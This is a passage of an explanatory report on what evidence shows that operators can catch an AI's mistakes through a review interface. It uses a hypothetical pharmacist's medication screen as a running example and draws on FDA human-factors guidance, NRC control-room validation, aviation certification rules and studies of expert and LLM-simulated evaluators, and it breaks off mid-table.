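In Category 1, the manufacturer provides a conclusion and a short summary. In Category 2, it adds descriptions of the users, uses, environments, training and interface, a summary of known problems, and its reasons for not submitting test data. In Category 3, it provides a full report, including the use-related risk analysis and the validation test.

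The wording of C leaves room for judgment about when a modification affects a critical task. In the draft that the new guidance replaced, transcribed in Innolitics' *2022 Draft FDA Guidance* (2022), FDA advised manufacturers to ask whether a change influences the user's perception, thinking or physical interaction with the device. Moving the kidney result from a separate panel into the order's row would have been such a change.

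That draft had no Decision Point D, and a "yes" at C led straight to Category 3. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026), a specialist in device regulation explains that the draft had appeared to increase the number of submissions needing human-factors data, and that FDA added D to address this concern.

Under D, a manufacturer may not have to submit test data for a new single-use blood lancet. The lancet has critical tasks, but its interface is simple and resembles those of lancets that have been on the market for many years. The users, uses and environment are the same, and the existing risk controls are sufficient. Fiala and Maiorana therefore place it in Category 2. They place an implantable infusion pump in Category 3 when its manufacturer replaces the physician's monochrome programming screen with a color touchscreen, because the change affects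 critical tasks on a complex interface with a history of known use errors.

The pharmacist's screen would probably fall into Category 3 because it is new, it has critical tasks, and FDA's description of complex interfaces, as Lenz quotes it, includes devices that involve monitoring. The developer might reply that pharmacists have checked medication orders on screens for decades. That history of safe use may not carry over, because those pharmacists checked the orders themselves, while this one looks for mistakes among orders that an AI has already approved.

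The boundary is imprecise. Fiala and Maiorana declined to give a fixed definition of a complex interface, partly because features such as AI keep changing what complexity means. They describe D as a judgment on all the evidence, in which each factor's weight varies with the device. Lenz asks whether a history of safe use could ever outweigh complexity, which the guidance does not seem to settle.

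A device's category determines what its manufacturer submits, but does not excuse the manufacturer from testing. Fiala said a Category 1 device faces the same standard of validation testing as a similar Category 3 device. FDA recommends that manufacturers keep their human-factors records even when they don't submit them, and Lenz thinks the agency may look at those records more closely during inspections. In her experience, reviewers expect to see the results of human-factors studies anyway, so she advises companies to have them ready.

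A hospital buying the screen therefore cannot conclude from FDA authorization alone that the agency examined a test with operators. It can ask the developer which category the submission fell into and, for Category 3, request the validation report.

### The AI alone and the AI with its operator

FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers the operator's role in more detail. The agency published it for comment on 7 January 2025 and had not finalized it by June 2026, so anyone relying on it should first check for a final version.

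In the draft, FDA asks the manufacturer to describe how much the device automates compared with the usual workflow, and how clinicians will use its output. For settings that users can change, such as alert thresholds, FDA also asks the manufacturer to explain who may change them, how users can tell which setting is active, and how the settings could affect decisions. Suppose an administrator at the hypothetical hospital makes the AI less strict, so it sends fewer orders back to doctors. More unsafe approvals would then appear on the pharmacist's screen, and she might not know unless the screen showed the new setting.

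AI developers often use "validation" for the stage at which they tune a model or choose between versions. In the draft, FDA reserves the word for objective evidence that the device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use, and it wants manufacturers to avoid the other meaning in their submissions. A developer who advertises that the medication AI was "validated on 50,000 orders" may therefore mean only that engineers used those orders to adjust the model, with no pharmacist involved.

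The draft has separate appendices for performance validation (C) and usability evaluation (D), and a review interface needs evidence of both kinds. A developer can measure the AI's standalone performance by running it on past orders for which experts have established the right answer. FDA's principles of good machine learning practice, which the draft refers to, emphasize the performance of the human-AI team (here, the pharmacist and the AI together) over that of the model alone.

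An AI can detect more errors on its own without reducing the number that get past human review. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 orders are unsafe, and that the AI sends back 180 of them and approves 20. Pharmacists catch 5 of those 20, so 15 unsafe orders get through. A new version of the AI sends back 185, but pharmacists have come to trust it and catch none of the 15 it approves. The AI's standalone detection rate has risen from 90% to 92.5%, but 15 unsafe orders still get through. To discover this, the developer would have to study pharmacists working with both versions, for example in a reader study, where many operators judge many cases.

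Such an update might reach the market without any new operator data. Fiala and Maiorana present an FDA example in which a manufacturer changes its software algorithm's ability to detect gastrointestinal lesions. The interface, users, uses, environment, training and labelling stay the same, so the submission is Category 1. FDA may also authorize planned changes to an AI function in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

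The Category 1 result makes sense if the operator's performance depends only on the things listed in Decision Point B. But how well a person reviews AI decisions also depends on how often the AI is wrong and what its mistakes look like. The agency can examine the algorithm's accuracy elsewhere in the submission, and the manufacturer still has to manage the risks of the change. Even so, if the AI changes while the pharmacist's screen stays the same, the catch rate measured with the old version may no longer be accurate.

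## What evidence do nuclear and aviation regulators ask for?

People supervised automatic systems in nuclear plants and airliners long before AI could check a medication order. Regulators in both sectors want evidence that trained operators can do their jobs with the equipment, and they approve a whole reactor or aircraft design. Their rules don't apply to the developer of the pharmacist's screen, but the test methods are still worth using, particularly those from nuclear power, where operators have to notice when an automatic system has gone wrong.

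### The nuclear review model

Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a plant or certifies a reactor design, its staff review the applicant's human-factors work. Their detailed criteria are in the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, known as NUREG-0711, whose third revision dates from 2012. Like FDA's guidance, it is not law. It divides a human-factors program into twelve elements, which fall into four stages:

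- Planning and analysis: program management, operating experience, the allocation of functions to people or machines, task analysis, staffing and qualifications, and important human actions.
- Design: the interface, the procedures and the training program.
- Verification and validation, which form a single element.
- Implementation and operation: a check that the finished plant matches the validated design, and monitoring of human performance afterwards.

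*Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3* (O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger, 2012) describes the approach as top-down. The team starts with the plant's goals, works out which functions achieve them, assigns each function to people or machines, and breaks the functions into tasks. It designs displays and controls only after these steps. At the hospital, this sequence would lead the team to ask which orders the AI should be able to release at all, a question that a project about a screen can easily skip.

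Important human actions resemble FDA's critical tasks, but FDA selects critical tasks only by how severe the harm could be. A nuclear applicant also uses a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely various chains of failures are and how much each human action affects the result.

### Checking the interface against tasks and guidelines

NUREG-0711 separates two checks of the design from the test with operators. One, task support verification, compares the interface with the task analysis. The applicant records a discrepancy if a display that operators need is missing, or if it shows the right quantity with too little precision. A display that serves no task is also a discrepancy, because clutter can distract people. On the pharmacist's screen, a missing kidney result would be a discrepancy, as would an undated result if the task analysis requires her to distinguish today's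 value from yesterday's.

Design verification compares the interface with human-factors guidelines. The NRC publishes such guidelines in *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700), which applicants can use if they have no suitable style guide of their own. For each guideline, the applicant judges the interface acceptable or discrepant, and the NRC counts partial compliance as discrepant. A discrepancy may also prompt a wider search. For example, if one display presents data in an unsuitable format, others may too.

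A developer who says that a review interface "meets NUREG-0700" is reporting a design verification result. Under the NRC's model, a plant with that result would still need to undergo its main test.

### One validation, step by step

Integrated system validation tests the hardware, software, procedures and people together against performance requirements. It takes place after the applicant has resolved all significant discrepancies from verification. A utility might need this validation if it replaces the panels in a control room with computer screens.

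The people who run the test must never have belonged to the design team, although they may work for the same company. In ISO's terms, a test run by the company's own staff is still a first-party activity, but this rule keeps designers from evaluating their own work.

The utility first chooses which conditions to test, since it cannot test them all. The NRC expects the sample to cover normal operation, accidents, and failures of the instruments and displays. Some tasks should follow written procedures and others should require judgment. The sample should also include situations in which operators monitor an automatic system that is important to risk, and conditions that make people perform worse, such as fatigue or a burst of alarms after a quiet period. The NRC also asks for situations designed to provoke errors, to test whether crews recover from them.

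One suitable scenario combines a leak with a failed detector. In a pressurized water reactor, a broken steam-generator tube lets radioactive water leak from the reactor's circuit into the steam circuit. Radiation monitors on the steam side normally reveal the leak. If they have failed, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. The pharmacist faces a similar problem when the AI marks the blood-thinner order as safe, because the usual warning is absent and she has to reach the right conclusion from other evidence.

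The NRC warns applicants against favouring textbook accidents, scenarios that are easy to run, and scenarios in which they expect only good outcomes. A test of the pharmacist's screen that contained no unsafe approvals would be an extreme case of the last mistake.

For each scenario, the utility writes down the plant's starting condition, the failures and when they occur, the staffing, and the data to collect. It also scripts answers for the test staff who play colleagues outside the control room, because otherwise one crew might get more helpful telephone calls than another.

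The test normally takes place in a simulator. The simulator has to contain the complete interface, including displays the scenario does not use, because neighbouring displays can affect how people use the relevant ones. It should match the real control room in layout, lighting and noise. Data should also arrive with the same delays as in the plant, which is easy to neglect when testing software. Suppose the pharmacist's test system shows the new kidney result from the start, but the real system receives it at six in the morning, after the AI has approved the order. The test would then leave out the hardest part of her task.

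The participants must be people who will operate the plant, so trainers and engineers cannot replace licensed operators. They should reflect the workforce in qualifications, experience and age, and the utility should test both minimum and maximum staffing. It must exclude members of the design organization and anyone who took part in earlier evaluations, and it may not select crews for their ability. The NRC does not set a minimum number of crews. Each crew should face a similar range of scenarios, in varying order.

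Test crews train much as plant staff do, until their performance stops improving, but they do not rehearse the test scenarios. That standard suits plants that periodically retrain their staff. Testing a review interface this way would overstate how well it works for real users who get one short online course.

### Measures, pass criteria and discrepancies

The utility measures performance at several levels. In the leak scenario, it might record whether the plant stayed within its safety limits, how long the crew took to identify the leak, and how long operators spent searching for the right display. It also measures workload and situation awareness, which is how closely the crew's understanding of the plant matches its actual condition. Measuring only the outcome would miss cases where the crew kept the plant safe but misunderstood what was wrong.

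Some measures decide whether the design passes, and others only help to explain the results. The utility has to say which are which, give a criterion for each measure, and explain where the criterion came from. NUREG-0711 recognizes four sources:

- a performance requirement from an engineering analysis;
- the performance of one existing system that serves as a benchmark;
- a norm based on many earlier systems;
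- the judgment of experts.

All four could in principle provide a minimum catch rate for the pharmacist's screen. The benchmark may be the most practical, because the hospital could measure how many unsafe orders its pharmacists caught before it introduced the AI. It would need to choose that benchmark carefully, since a poor existing process would set the target too low.

Applicants who submit a test plan for NRC review must include the detailed scenarios, measures and criteria. The NRC rejects a plan that leaves these to be worked out later. Unlike FDA, which sets no pass mark, it requires applicants to commit in advance to criteria for passing, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

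When performance falls short of a criterion, the utility records what the NRC calls a human engineering discrepancy. If the criterion was pass/fail, the utility must resolve the discrepancy before the design can be accepted. It must also correct any other discrepancy that could reduce the safety margin below an acceptable level. It may instead justify leaving the design unchanged if a discrepancy has a smaller potential effect on safety. It must consider discrepancies together as well as individually, because several minor ones can add up to a serious problem.

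After correcting a fault, the utility generally repeats the method that found it. For example, if crews missed a leak in the simulator, reviewing the new drawings would not normally be enough to resolve the fault.

### From the simulator to the plant

A good simulator result matters only if it predicts performance in real operation. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997), in *Integrated System Validation*, an NRC report known as NUREG/CR-6393, treat that prediction as an inference that the applicant has to defend. They base it on four forms of validity, which a team testing the pharmacist's screen could apply as follows:

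1. System representation: the screen, the AI, the pharmacists and the ward conditions in the test resemble the real ones.
2. Performance representation: the measures capture what matters, such as unsafe orders caught in time, and not just clicks or satisfaction.
3. Test design: the way the team runs the test does not itself produce the result.
4. Statistical conclusion: the data are sufficient for the conclusion that the team draws from them.

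A failure in any one of these undermines the inference. For example, an observer who leans forward whenever an unsafe order appears can alert participants to it, which undermines the test however realistic the simulator is. The NRC warns that test staff can give such cues without meaning to. It asks applicants to run a pilot study first, with people who will not take part in the real test.

Applicants should also allow a margin of error, because performance may vary more at work than in tests, and they should document the test's limitations. One limitation the NRC gives as an example is a simulator session that lacks the conflict between safety and productivity that operators face at work. A pharmacist with forty orders waiting and a ward on the phone faces that conflict, so results from a calm test session could overstate the share of errors she catches at work.

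NUREG-0711 also applies more directly than FDA's submission categories to an AI that changes while its interface stays the same. When a plant modification affects operators' performance, the validation should cover the affected tasks even if the interface has not changed. A minor modification may not need a new test. By this reasoning, a new version of the medication AI would require new evidence from pharmacists if its errors became much rarer or harder to spot. This extends the nuclear guidance, since the 2012 text has no criteria specific to machine learning.

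### Flight-deck equipment

Aviation has a shorter rule for equipment that pilots of large aircraft operate from their normal seats. The US version is 14 CFR 25.1302, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted in 2013, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a closely matching provision, CS 25.1302. The applicant must show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely perform all the tasks associated with its intended function, both when they use it alone and when they use it with the other equipment on the flight deck.

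More specifically, the equipment must:

- provide the controls and information that the tasks require, clearly and with suitable precision;
- make them accessible enough for the urgency, frequency and duration of the tasks;
- let pilots know what effect their actions have had, where safety depends on knowing;
- behave predictably and allow pilots to intervene;
- help pilots, as far as practicable, to manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service.

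The duty to help with errors does not cover malicious or reckless acts, much as FDA excludes abnormal use. It also does not cover errors of skill in flying the aircraft by hand.

Most of these requirements would transfer easily to the pharmacist's screen, but predictable behaviour is harder to achieve with AI. The system may approve one order and send back another that looks the same to her, and she may be unable to tell why.

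FAA and EASA guidance accepts several means of showing compliance:

- A statement of similarity compares the equipment with equipment that already has approval.
- A design description uses drawings and text to show, for example, where a control is.
- A calculation or analysis might establish whether pilots can see a display from their seats.
- An evaluation lets people try the equipment in a mock-up, simulator or aircraft, before the design is necessarily final.
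- A test is similar to an evaluation but uses equipment that conforms to the final design.

An applicant can combine these kinds of evidence, and novel or complex equipment needs more evaluations and tests. A familiar fuel gauge might need little more than a statement of similarity. A display that recommends where to land after an engine failure would need to be evaluated or tested with pilots, because an analysis has to assume how they will respond, and those assumptions can be wrong, as some were for the Boeing 737 MAX.

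The rule does not set a maximum error rate, so the authority must judge whether the evidence is enough. It approves the aircraft design with the equipment installed for a stated function, so approval to display the weather would not extend to choosing a route around a storm. Equipment can also have its own approval, but that alone does not authorize anyone to install it in a particular aircraft.

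### EASA's proposal for AI

Existing aviation rules may not be adequate for machine learning. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, considers the relevant paragraphs of the specifications for smaller aeroplanes insufficient, and has consulted on a special condition for systems that use machine learning. EASA is trying to write a general framework. Its *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* lists the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, under 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. EASA presents it as a response to the section of the EU AI Act that includes Article 14.

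The proposal covers two levels of AI. Level 1 assists a person, and Level 2 is "human-AI teaming", which AIN (2024) reported EASA as saying prepares the way for systems that take decisions automatically. The hospital's AI looks more like Level 2 because it releases orders unless the pharmacist holds them. It would resemble Level 1 if it only highlighted doubtful orders and left every decision to her.

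FOR-DEC AI, an example of possible AI assistance in aviation, helps cockpit crews organize information and compare options, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot remains the decision-maker and can trace the software's reasoning. Even if both claims are true, a test would still have to establish whether pilots notice when the software leaves out the best option.

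The rulemaking builds on a concept paper that EASA published in March 2024, according to the terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. In that paper, EASA divides human factors for AI into five topics. For the pharmacist's screen, each would call for different evidence:

- Operational explainability concerns what users can learn about how the AI reached a result. Pharmacists could judge a mixture of right and wrong approvals with the AI's explanations in view.
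- Human-AI teaming concerns how people and the system work together. A simulated shift could show whether the pharmacist knows which orders the AI has already released.
- Modality of interaction and style of interface includes the choice between, say, speech and touch. If the screen accepted spoken commands, the team would need to test them in ward noise.
- Error management could involve recording close calls, as in an FDA validation test.
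- Failure management could involve cutting off the laboratory results and timing how long she takes to realize that they have stopped.

These examples are only a plausible adaptation, since EASA wrote its topics for aviation. In the concept paper, EASA also adjusts its objectives to the risk of the application, so a minor aid would need less evidence than a system that can endanger an aircraft.

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that EASA moved over-reliance on AI from the ethics objectives to the human-factors objectives. That seems a better place for it, because a developer might answer an ethics question with a policy statement, while a human-factors objective lends itself to a test with pilots using a system that is sometimes wrong.

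None of this is binding yet. The comment period on the proposal closed in March 2026, and Ryan reports that on 10 September EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments. A second proposal is supposed to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that it would follow in 2026, but it had not been published as of September.

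Applicants can use the concept paper in the meantime to prepare for approval, although EASA says it is not definitive guidance and does not guarantee final approval. In June 2026, EASA (2026) invited comments on a new edition that adds Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. If nobody is present to review decisions, the system has to be safe without human review.

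NPA 2025-07 is still a draft, so citing it proves little. Other forms of contact with the regulator prove even less. At EASA's conference in September, for example, attendees voted to award gold, silver and bronze medals to AI projects, and FOR-DEC AI was among the finalists. A medal would show only that attendees voted for the project, though it might look impressive on a product page.

### The two sectors side by side

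EASA's AI proposal is not final, so this comparison uses the established nuclear and flight-deck approaches.

| | Nuclear control room | Flight deck |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Crews of representative plant operators, at different staffing levels | Qualified pilots with training on the equipment |
| Where | A simulator that closely matches the control room | A mock-up, simulator or aircraft; formal tests use equipment that conforms to the final design |
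| On what | Normal operation, accidents, failed instruments, heavy workload and the monitoring of automatic systems | The tasks that belong to the equipment's intended function, including the management of expected errors |
| Who judges | A validation team separate from the designers applies the pass criteria; NRC staff review the results and may observe | The applicant presents the evidence; the FAA or EASA decides whether it shows compliance |

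## Why can design documents and expert opinion not replace studies of operators?

A developer who has never tested a review interface with operators may still have plenty of paperwork: specifications, accuracy figures for the AI, a completed guideline checklist and a favourable report from a consultant. The argument that these cannot support a claim of good human factors runs as follows:

1. The claim is about what operators do with the interface, such as whether pharmacists catch unsafe approvals.
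2. Nobody can reliably deduce what operators will do from the design, the AI's accuracy or compliance with guidelines.
3. Operators often fail to notice their own errors, so their opinions do not reveal them.
4. Someone therefore has to observe how operators perform.

Whether a claim needs evidence about operators depends on the developer's wording. A claim that the screen's text meets a size guideline does not describe operators, so it needs no study of them. A claim that the screen is "human-factors certified" does need such evidence, because a hospital will probably take it to mean that pharmacists can do their job with the screen. Whether design documents and expert opinion can provide that evidence depends on how well people can predict operators' behaviour and how much operators know about their own mistakes.

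### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, a surface on the tail. A high reading from a single sensor could activate it. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

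The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Following FAA guidance, Boeing had made four assumptions about unwanted movements of this kind:

- Pilots would readily recognize the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
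- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

On this basis Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined which safety requirements the design had to meet.

Boeing did test pilots in a simulator that moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have, but the test did not include the sensor failure that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the false reading also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The airline crews therefore had to work out which of several warnings to deal with first, whereas the pilots in the simulator had only one problem to recognize.

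The NTSB compared the two accident flights with an earlier flight on the Lion Air aircraft, which had the same fault but landed safely. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The crew that landed safely switched off the automatic movement only after it had happened several times. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the pilots kept countering it with the switches on their control columns.

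The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany such a failure, and that the agency develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had already reported that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

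The NTSB report shows that experienced engineers, working from official guidance and with some test data, can be wrong about what trained professionals will do. A developer who writes "the pharmacist will see the kidney result and hold the order" in a risk file is making the same kind of assumption, usually with less evidence. Even a test could repeat Boeing's omission if it showed the pharmacist one unsafe order with no phone calls or other alerts to handle. The report does not establish that a fuller simulator test would have prevented the crashes, because the NTSB relied on preliminary accident findings and acknowledged that training and experience also affect how pilots respond.

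### Accuracy figures and guidelines

The AI's accuracy is an equally poor guide to what people achieve with it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomized study in which members of the public used large language models (LLMs) for help with medical scenarios. The researchers also gave the models exam-style questions on matching topics. The models scored higher on the questions than they did with people in 26 of 30 comparisons, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. So a hospital that chose the model with the best exam score would have little reason to expect the best results with patients. Pharmacists know far more than the public, so the gap may be smaller for them, but a developer would have to measure it.

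Guidelines describe features of the screen, but automation bias also seems to vary with the task and how accountable people are for the result, as well as with the interface, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Two hospitals could install the same compliant screen and catch different shares of the AI's errors because only one of them reviews missed errors with its staff.

### How far experts agree

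If the design does not settle the matter, an expert might still be able to judge it from experience. One way to test this is to ask whether several experts reach the same judgment. *The evaluator effect* (2003) reviews eleven studies of three common methods:

- In a cognitive walkthrough, an evaluator goes through a task step by step and asks whether a user would know what to do.
- In a heuristic evaluation, an evaluator compares the interface with general design principles.
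- In a thinking-aloud study, an evaluator watches users who describe their thoughts as they work.

The average agreement between any two evaluators who used the same method on the same system ranged from 5% to 65%. At 5%, if two evaluators listed twenty different problems between them, only one would appear on both lists. Both novice and experienced evaluators disagreed, and they did so about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

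Experts miss many usability issues even when they pool their findings. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), five experts together found 57% of the issues in one app and 63% in another. More experts would probably have found more, but even a complete list of problems does not include a catch rate. An expert can warn that pharmacists may overlook a result in a side panel, but cannot know whether one in fifty will overlook it or one in two.

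Evaluators also disagree when they analyze studies of operators. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators analyze the same four videotaped test sessions. Only 20% of the 93 problems appeared on all four lists, and 46% appeared on just one. Agreement was better for severe problems, but all four evaluators still found only 41% of them. Recruiting real pharmacists is therefore not enough if a single observer decides what went wrong. Using several observers would help, as would measures that need little interpretation. For example, anyone can check the system's log to see whether a pharmacist held the unsafe order before the nurse gave the dose.

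### What operators can report

Interviewing operators can reveal weaknesses in an interface that observing them does not. FDA considers it fairly common for a participant to make no errors on critical tasks and then point out something confusing that could have caused one. Interviews are much less useful for finding errors that the participant never noticed.

People notice a mistake more easily when the interface responds differently to a wrong action than to a right one. Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, watched ten people use mobile apps that were new to them. One participant, looking for a lesson about food and drink, went to the "review" tab because she wrongly remembered seeing something relevant there. That sort of mistake soon becomes apparent, because the expected lesson does not appear. A pharmacist who leaves an unsafe order approved gets no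 such sign, because the row disappears from the queue just as it would if the order were safe.

This affects what pharmacists prefer as well as what they report. Suppose a team compares two versions of the screen. Version A shows a green tick and a one-line summary for each order. Version B makes the pharmacist open the latest laboratory results before she can clear an order for a high-risk drug. In a test with 20 unsafe approvals, pharmacists catch 12 with version A and 17 with version B, but most of them say they prefer version A. Their preference is reasonable, because they noticed every extra click in version B but did not know about the eight unsafe approvals they missed with version A. A satisfaction survey would therefore reflect the extra clicks but not the five more unsafe approvals that pharmacists caught with version B.

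Preference still matters, because pharmacists who dislike a screen may find ways around it. When a manufacturer changes a device to fix a known use problem, FDA suggests that, in addition to the usual performance test, the manufacturer show participants the old and new designs and ask which is better and whether the change will prevent the error.

### Participants simulated by language models

A newer way to avoid recruiting operators is to simulate them with a language model. The developer gives the model a description of a person, a task and pictures of the screen, then records the choices and comments it generates. This is cheap, and a developer can run hundreds of simulated participants overnight.

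The most encouraging results come from surveys. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a simulation of 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4's predictions of the average effects correlated at about 0.85 to 0.94 with the effects in real people. A high correlation does not show that the predicted effects are the right size. The correlation would be a perfect 1 even if every predicted effect were twice the real one. A high correlation is therefore not enough to support a claim about a review interface, which needs the actual catch rate.

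Simulation works less well when the task is to use a screen. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used twelve first-click tests from real design projects, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks. A first-click test shows people a still image of an interface and asks where they would click first to complete a task. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the same images and instructions, a list of the clickable areas, and a description of the participants.

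The model's distribution of clicks differed significantly from people's in 53% of the tasks. A designer who relied on the model would have been wrong about people's most common choice in 29% of tasks. The model also used fewer options, about 5 per task compared with 9 for people, and usually gave one of them the overwhelming majority of clicks. The clicks it left out included those of people who had misunderstood a label, which a usability test is meant to find.

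Changing the method did not help much. When the researchers simulated participants one at a time instead of as a group, the spread differed from that of human participants in 96% of the tasks. Using a newer model, GPT-5.2, did not bring the simulated clicks meaningfully closer to human clicks, even with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The simulated answers also overstated how often people noticed important information on the screen, which would be a serious fault in a test of whether pharmacists see a kidney result.

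All three researchers have ties to UXtweak, which runs a user-research platform, so they have a commercial interest in tests with real people. They also tested only OpenAI's models and ran each setup once, after trial runs had shown little variation. But Zhong and colleagues, who work at a university and are more hopeful about simulation, found a similar pattern. GPT-4 completed every task in two mobile apps and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 97%, compared with 88% for ten human participants. The participants' comments revealed ten points of possible confusion, compared with three from all the model runs combined.

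One likely reason is that the models had a complete record of the earlier screens, so they did not misremember where things were, as people did. A simulated pharmacist with the whole record in view might likewise never forget that the patient's kidney function was already poor the day before.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares how 31 user simulators and 451 people talked with an AI system across 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed too little frustration, so the AI systems succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did.

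The size of the error in simulation varies, so a developer cannot apply a fixed correction. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the AI systems failed every time with simulated users on the hardest group of tasks but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On a group of moderately difficult tasks, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39% of the time with people. When the study of medical assistants replaced each participant with a simulated user, the models scored better, and the results correlated only weakly with those from real people.

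Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found signs of bias and shallow judgment when GPT-4o stood in for 30 people, but they present this as a case study of the difficulties rather than a general conclusion about simulating participants. None of these experiments asked simulated people to catch an AI's wrong decisions on a review screen, so their figures do not apply directly to that task.

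Even so, simulated pharmacists would probably make the screen look better than it is, because a language model can read every row with the same care at the end of a shift as at the start. If the model resembles the AI that checked the orders, it may also share some of that system's blind spots, which would distort the result in the other direction. Newer models may well catch more unsafe orders, but that would not make them better at imitating a tired pharmacist. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) proposes a simulation method to help with early design decisions and says that it does not replace human studies.

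### When can a developer borrow earlier evidence?

The best objection to requiring a new test from a small software project is that regulators do not always require one. FDA may accept a new blood lancet without new validation data, and aviation authorities may accept a statement that a fuel gauge resembles an approved one. Both practices would be mistakes if every claim needed its own study.

They are reasonable because the manufacturer borrows existing evidence about the people who use similar equipment, instead of collecting its own. The developer of a review interface can do the same if an earlier study covered a similar screen, similar operators and an AI that made similar mistakes. The borrowing fails in several situations:

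- **The earlier evidence does not exist.** A record of safe use is informative only if someone would have noticed the failures. When a pharmacist misses an unsafe approval and the patient bleeds, the ward may blame the illness. Five years without complaints could then mean that the screen works, or that nobody checked.
- **The task is different.** Pharmacists' long record of checking orders themselves is an example.
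- **The AI is different.** Its errors may be rarer or harder to spot.
- **The working conditions are different.** A result from a pharmacist with 60 orders an hour says little about one with 200.

Boeing told the NTSB that its assessment of the 737 MAX, a derivative of an earlier 737, used the same assumptions about pilots that it used for all its models. Long use may have made those assumptions look safer than they were. They did not account for the combination of warnings that came with a false sensor reading.

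Cost is a fair objection to a large validation test, but a weaker one to testing at all. Zhong and colleagues paid each participant $25 for a session that lasted 55 minutes on average. At that rate, ten participants would cost $250. Their sessions would take about nine hours, plus the time to prepare and analyze them. Pharmacists would cost more, but even ten of them could expose a bad design. A volunteer project that cannot afford this can publish its software and describe what it has checked, without claiming that operators catch errors with it.

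### What inspections and automated checks establish

Inspecting an interface is better at disproving a claim than at proving one. Inspection is enough to show that the pharmacist cannot find the kidney result if it appears nowhere on her screen, but if it does appear, only her behaviour can show whether she looks at it and understands it.

FDA also accepts analysis for studying situations too dangerous to simulate. A team can repeat automated checks with every release, because a program can confirm within minutes that an update has not removed the hold button, while a study of pharmacists takes weeks.

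Language models may be more useful as inspectors than as substitute operators. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, a model found 73% and 77% of the usability issues in the two apps, more than the five experts combined. Zhong and colleagues also had more success when they told the models to rate how confusing each screen was as they went through the app. When a model flagged a screen, the odds that a person had also found it confusing were 2.2 to 7.5 times higher, depending on the run. The predictions were much less reliable when the models saw single screens without the steps that led to them. These figures are rough because there were only ten human participants.

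For the pharmacist's screen, each kind of check could support a limited statement:

| Check | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | Every row has a hold button, and a hold reaches the cabinet within two seconds | Whether pharmacists hold the right orders |
| Guideline review | The text is legible, and the icons for "sending" and "held" look different | Whether pharmacists read them correctly under pressure |
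| Expert review | Specialists found certain likely problems, which the team then fixed | Which problems they missed, and how often operators would make errors |
| Language model as inspector | Certain screens may confuse people | Whether they do, and whether pharmacists miss unsafe orders as a result |
| Interviews with pharmacists | They find the screen clear and are willing to use it | Errors they did not notice |

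A team that does these checks first will get more from its study. If the pharmacists spend their session struggling with a mislabelled button that an inspector could have found, the team will learn little about whether the pharmacists catch the AI's mistakes.

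## How well do people review AI decisions?

In experiments, trained professionals catch many of an AI system's mistakes but miss others. How many they catch depends on the type of mistake, how rare it is, what the screen shows and how well they do the task without help. A study that ignores these factors can make a poor review interface look safe.

### Pharmacists checking filled prescriptions

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that resembles the hypothetical pharmacist's work at the screen. Thirty licensed US pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference photograph of the right drug, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist made 100 checks alone and 100 with advice from an AI system. In each set, 24 of the 100 bottles held the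 wrong drug.

Half of the pharmacists received advice that marked whether the pills' imprint, color, shape and score line matched the reference. The other half also saw a chart of how certain the AI was. The advice was wrong in 18 of the 100 checks. It flagged a correct bottle in 16 of these and approved a wrong drug in two.

The table gives the share of correct decisions. Pharmacists working alone received no advice, so that column shows their overall result for the same kind of bottle.

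| Bottle and advice | Alone | Plain advice | Advice with certainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
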